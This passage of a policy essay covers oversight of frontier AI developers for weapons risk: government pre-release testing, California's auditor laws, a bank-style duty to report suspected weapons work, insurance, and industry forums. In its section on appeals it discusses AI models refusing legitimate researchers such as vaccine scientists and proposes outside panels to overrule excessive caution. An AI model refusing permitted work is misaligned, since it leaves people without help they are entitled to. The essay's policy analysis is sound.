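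In the United States, the obvious recipient is CAISI, which leads a multi-agency group that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It could judge the results better if it had access to classified intelligence. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that companies lack the classified information they need to understand state and terrorist threats, while governments lack the companies' technical knowledge and data on suspicious users. The paper proposes partnerships in which staff from both sides hold security clearances.

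Hersman and Nelson also think companies focus too much on a lone attacker who wants to start a pandemic. Some companies publish tests for that danger but do not say whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. A submission law could correct this by listing the kinds of weapon that every developer must test for.

The duty to report test results would achieve little if officials merely filed them. A company can honestly report reassuring results from a weak test, so officials would need the right to repeat tests on the model itself. Foreign spies would want to steal the officials' files, which would show which models help most with which weapons. To reduce that risk, officials could read the most sensitive results on the developer's premises and take no copies, as chemical inspectors sometimes do.

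### Government testing and approval

An approval system would also let officials stop a release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejected that idea in June and set up a voluntary review instead. Developers that take part give the government a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials showed a draft of the rules to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

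*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft exempted open-weight models, although officials were considering including them. For weapons risks, open-weight models have the stronger case for review, because nobody can recall published weights. The review may also have little to do with CBRN weapons. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described it in July as a framework for testing models "on cyber". CAISI's separate agreements with developers are broader and allow it to test models before and after release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May.

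Under a compulsory version, a developer would submit the model with and without its safeguards. CAISI would test both, compare the results with a published threshold and delay the release if the safeguards were too weak. Export licensing puts a similar outside check on reactors.

Officials would first have to agree on the threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order on Fable 5. SecureBio fears that similar improvisation would be far more dangerous in biology, where capability is harder to measure. Thirty days would also be too short for a laboratory trial like the one with novices, which took months, so officials would have to rely mainly on written tests and shorter exercises, which are weaker evidence.

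An administration with the power to approve models could use it to punish companies, for example by leaving an application unanswered during a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Congress could reduce that danger with published criteria, a fast appeal to a court, and a deadline after which the company may go ahead. With a deadline, however, an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

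SecureBio suggests a milder rule that would require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or uses. Congress could adopt this without creating a licence, but a developer with no government customers could ignore it.

### Independent auditors and California's two laws

Private auditors could do some of the work that governments lack the staff to do. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set rules for them. The first gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to show that they have expert staff, sound methods and no disabling conflicts of interest. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

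The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, lose their independence or have poor cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each approved organisation will report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before offering or carrying out an audit covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted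 ban lasts only while the auditor is working on the audit, so an auditor may still hope to be hired by the company once the audit ends.

The greatest weakness is that neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". Both laws also define a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For CBRN risk, that mainly means SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore still get a good audit report.

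SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This seems a sensible compromise because it rewards careful companies without giving them immunity.

Lehane reports that Illinois requires independent verification of developers' key safety disclosures. According to SecureBio, Virginia has ordered a study of voluntary verification, in which companies that pass would receive a seal of approval.

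Even a compulsory audit can fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor. California bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired. A public body could assign auditors and collect their fees from the industry. The law should also settle who may read the findings. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a signed report, and SB 813 protects an organisation's freedom to reach its own conclusions, but neither clearly gives these reviewers the right to publish their findings. METR accepted a possible veto by Anthropic over publication.

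Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California State Assembly. One opponent, the Business Software Alliance, objected to California having a separate system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). That objection would be serious if fifty states had compulsory audits, but it is weaker against a voluntary scheme whose managers must follow existing audit standards where practicable.

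### How banks report suspicious customers

An AI developer that finds possible weapons work currently decides for itself whether to tell anyone. American banks have much less choice about suspected financial crime. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a suspicious-activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money is linked to crime or that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, unless it finds a reasonable explanation.

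Suppose a small restaurant begins sending large sums to a foreign machinery company. The bank's software raises an alert, and an employee reviews the account. If the owner has bought a factory and is equipping it, the bank takes no further action. If nothing explains the payments, the bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. In an urgent case, it must call law enforcement immediately.

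The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which lets investigators search it. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and it must not tell the customer about the report. Federal law protects the bank if the customer sues over the report. The statute does not mention good faith, and courts have disagreed about whether the protection depends on it.

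Banks report far too many transactions as suspicious. A regulator can fine a bank heavily for missing a money launderer, while an unnecessary report costs the bank very little, so it files when in doubt. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, a median of about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks want lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so that figure probably understates the reports' value. But the economist Előd Takáts showed in 2011 how very high fines can defeat their own purpose, because banks "cry wolf" so often that their reports no longer help investigators tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones.

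### A reporting duty for AI developers

Copying the banks' rule would produce a similar flood of reports. A developer might have 100 million users, ten of whom are trying to make a weapon. If its classifier flagged nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of the others, the company would report about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine. If trained staff first reviewed each case and dismissed 95% of the innocent ones, about 50 would remain alongside the nine, and roughly 15% of the reports would be correct. Companies would therefore have to put human review before any report.

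| | Bank | AI developer, as adapted |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Reason to suspect crime, or a transaction nobody can explain | A trained reviewer has reason to suspect work on a CBRN weapon and finds no reasonable peaceful explanation |
| What is not enough | A software alert | A blocked question, or use from an unsupported country |
| Who receives it | FinCEN | One national office with weapons specialists |
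| Deadline | 30 days, with a telephone call if urgent | The same |
| Names | Included | Withheld at first, unless people are in immediate danger |
| Legal protection | Broad | For reports made in good faith, but not for reckless or invented ones |

Withholding users' names would suit biology, where legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. The office could compare an anonymous description with its own intelligence and ask a court for the user's identity only if the two together supported the suspicion. A scientist doing ordinary research would not be named in a government file.

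The chikungunya case might not meet this trigger, because disease research was a reasonable explanation. For such cases, a law could allow, but not require, an anonymous notice with the same legal protection. Otherwise a company worried about lawsuits might not report the research that an intelligence agency could best interpret.

A report to the government would not stop a user from moving to another developer's model. US banks may share information with each other about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, with legal protection if they follow the rules. A similar provision would let AI developers warn competitors without fear of a privacy or defamation claim. It should require a way to correct mistakes, since a wrongly suspected virologist could otherwise lose access to every frontier model.

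Lawmakers would also have to decide whether developers must look for weapons work. American online services must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but federal law does not make them search for it. If Congress took the same approach with weapons work, a developer could avoid the duty to report by not monitoring its users. Courts might treat developers as government agents if Congress ordered them to search, and apply the constitutional limits on searches. A ban on deliberate ignorance, like the one in export law, would be a workable compromise.

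The duty would make a company explain how it handles its suspicions, but only if the office could also inspect a sample of the cases the company chose not to report. Fines should be large for hiding a clear case and small for an honest misjudgement, because heavy fines for every missed case would bring back the banks' problem.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm, but usually only after it happens, and a disaster could cost far more than any company owns. Insurance would make the company pay for some of the risk in advance. In the earlier worked example, the company could still expect to gain $30 million from general release after counting its own losses, so an insurance premium above that amount would make it better off restricting the model. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, $30 million is the fair price of $150 billion of cover ($150 billion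 ÷ 5,000).

Cover of that size is about nine times the total compensation available under the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Private insurers would be very unlikely to offer it, since they commonly exclude biological and nuclear attacks from their policies. They would also have to guess the probability of a loss. If the true chance were 1 in 500,000, the fair premium would fall to $300,000, a negligible expense for a large developer.

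A government could run the insurance scheme itself and charge higher premiums to developers with poor audit results, much as the nuclear operators' insurer uses INPO's grades. This would reward developers for safeguards that auditors had checked. But premiums would still depend on a rough official estimate of the danger, and an attack might leave no evidence of which model, if any, the attacker had used.

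SecureBio proposes giving developers liability protection if they submit their models for independent testing and address the risks it finds. This would give a cautious company a reason to look for problems it might prefer not to know about. But if the tests were easy, a company could gain protection from lawsuits with a few weeks of work. Lawmakers should therefore make the protection partial and withdraw it from any company that conceals a result.

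### An appeal for refused users

Most oversight proposals push companies towards caution, but a vaccine researcher whom a company has refused to serve needs someone who can tell the company it was too cautious. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, offers a model. If a platform removes a user's post or account, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days. The platform must pay the fees if it loses. It must also engage with the process in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

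For AI, a panel of biologists and security specialists could hear appeals against bans, refusals of trusted access and blocks on whole fields of research, though not against every blocked question. If the panel's decisions were binding, the law should protect a company that gives someone access on the panel's orders, just as an exporter can rely on a licence it obtained honestly.

An attacker might use repeated appeals to learn what a classifier blocks. The panel could limit this by giving only its decision and a general reason. The panel, like the companies' own vetting, might also favour famous universities. To counter this, it could accept an assurance from the committees that review the safety of biological work at many research institutions, instead of requiring an expensive compliance department. A small laboratory could ask a neighbouring university's committee to vouch for it.

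An appeals panel would give the least help to people in countries a developer refuses to serve. It could hardly overrule a decision based on national security, but it could ask the developer to consider exceptions for hospitals and public health agencies.

### Forums where developers meet weapons specialists

Officials, auditors and appeal panels would need a common standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could draft part of it. Its guide to biological safeguards lists the available methods and describes the weaknesses of each, but does not recommend a combination. According to the guide, members' safety frameworks do not specify which methods suit biological risks. Member companies have also agreed to share information about threats and flaws. But the Forum cannot bind non-members, and because developers run it, it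 is poorly placed to judge them.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a California research institute, wants a broader group involved. On 8 and 9 April 2026 it brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists agreed in 1975 on precautions for early genetic engineering. The organisers hoped to start a new form of arms control that anticipates dangers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

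In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They reason that companies often notice a capability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it creates a real danger. The forum could supply a standard that no single company wrote, which the table's AI row lacks.

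The conference secretariat also adopted seven principles based on the meeting's discussions (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*). The companies that attended have therefore not promised to follow them. A standing forum would also need secure funding, since the reactor vendors' review meetings ended when the Carnegie Endowment suspended the project.

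For chemical weapons, the OPCW could contribute directly to oversight, but biology has no equivalent body. In March 2026, the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended that it keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. They also want it to work with national experts to develop warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. Governments could use those signs to train the staff who decide what to report.

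OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a more ambitious international forum led by the United States. It would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", in the words Lehane quotes. Like the NPT's bargain over peaceful technology, this would give members a reason to comply, but China would be unlikely to join an American-led forum.

### What companies now ask for

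OpenAI now asks for much more regulation than the United States has. In July 2026 it called for federal testing led by CAISI, independent audits, incident reports, security standards and protection for whistleblowers. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. It also endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and the DNA screening law AB 1864, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills it was now backing. Anthropic had accepted in June that a statute should let the government block unsafe deployments.

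OpenAI also wants developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model breaks into that organisation's systems. Lehane does not call for a duty to report users' suspected weapons work in either of his statements, or for a way for refused users to appeal to an outside body. Those two proposals would remove more decisions from a company's control than an audit would.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that OpenAI's request may have a commercial motive. It argues that a large developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about OpenAI's proposed additions to SB 53. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier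 research".

Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, not to start-ups. This is a good answer if lawmakers define the threshold by dangerous capability. A small company whose model gives serious help with a weapon should have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, and could receive public funds toward the cost of testing.

OpenAI also tells states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Federal officials are better placed to test for weapons risks because they can use classified intelligence. But if states followed this advice, nobody in the United States would have the power to require those tests until Congress acted. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

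### Secrecy, capture and surveillance

Publishing the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker, but complete secrecy would require the public to trust both the company and the regulator. Britain faces the same problem with secret surveillance. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how the authorities use their surveillance powers and publishes an annual report. An inspector for AI could likewise read the secret files and publish how many models officials tested, how many releases they delayed and how often companies ignored their advice. The rules of the review would be much less useful to an attacker than the test details, so the case for keeping the whole White House framework secret is weak.

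Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. A regulator that refused to hire any of them would be independent of the industry but would lack the expertise to oversee it. Longer waiting periods before officials and auditors can join a developer would help, as would salaries high enough to keep them. Political pressure is a separate danger. Axios reported that a former Anthropic employee was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. A fixed term would protect a director from both the industry and the White House.

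Every form of monitoring also intrudes on ordinary users. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its guide that it is hard to detect abuse accurately without violating privacy or flagging harmless research, and that identity checks exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A legal duty to report would also increase police interest in users' messages. Banks must report suspected crime of almost any kind, and legislators would be tempted to extend an AI duty from nerve agents to illegal drugs or immigration offences. The statute should therefore limit the duty to CBRN weapons and forbid officials to use the reports for anything else.

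Other governments could copy the reporting duty for worse purposes. An authoritarian state might require developers to report "weapons work" and define it to include a dissident's research on a chemical accident. A developer operating there would have to obey, resist or leave. In a democracy, the office that receives reports should be separate from the departments that buy AI or conduct military operations, since those departments have their own reasons to want information about a developer or a foreign laboratory.

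### Developers in other countries

A government can require foreign developers to meet its standard before they sell to its residents, as the EU does. This gives a company with many customers there a strong reason to comply. The requirement does little about published model weights, which people can download even if the developer has no office in the country.

Governments could recognise one another's tests so that developers don't have to repeat them in every market. They could also agree to delay publishing the weights of models that exceed a common CBRN threshold. China prefers to work through the UN, but years of negotiation have not produced a way to verify compliance with even the Biological Weapons Convention. A smaller agreement on testing methods would be easier to reach, because it would not require any government to reveal its own weapons research or accept foreign inspectors.

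Until such an agreement covers the main publishers of open-weight models, national oversight will also have to cover the companies that sell the materials a downloaded model cannot provide, such as synthetic DNA and controlled chemicals.
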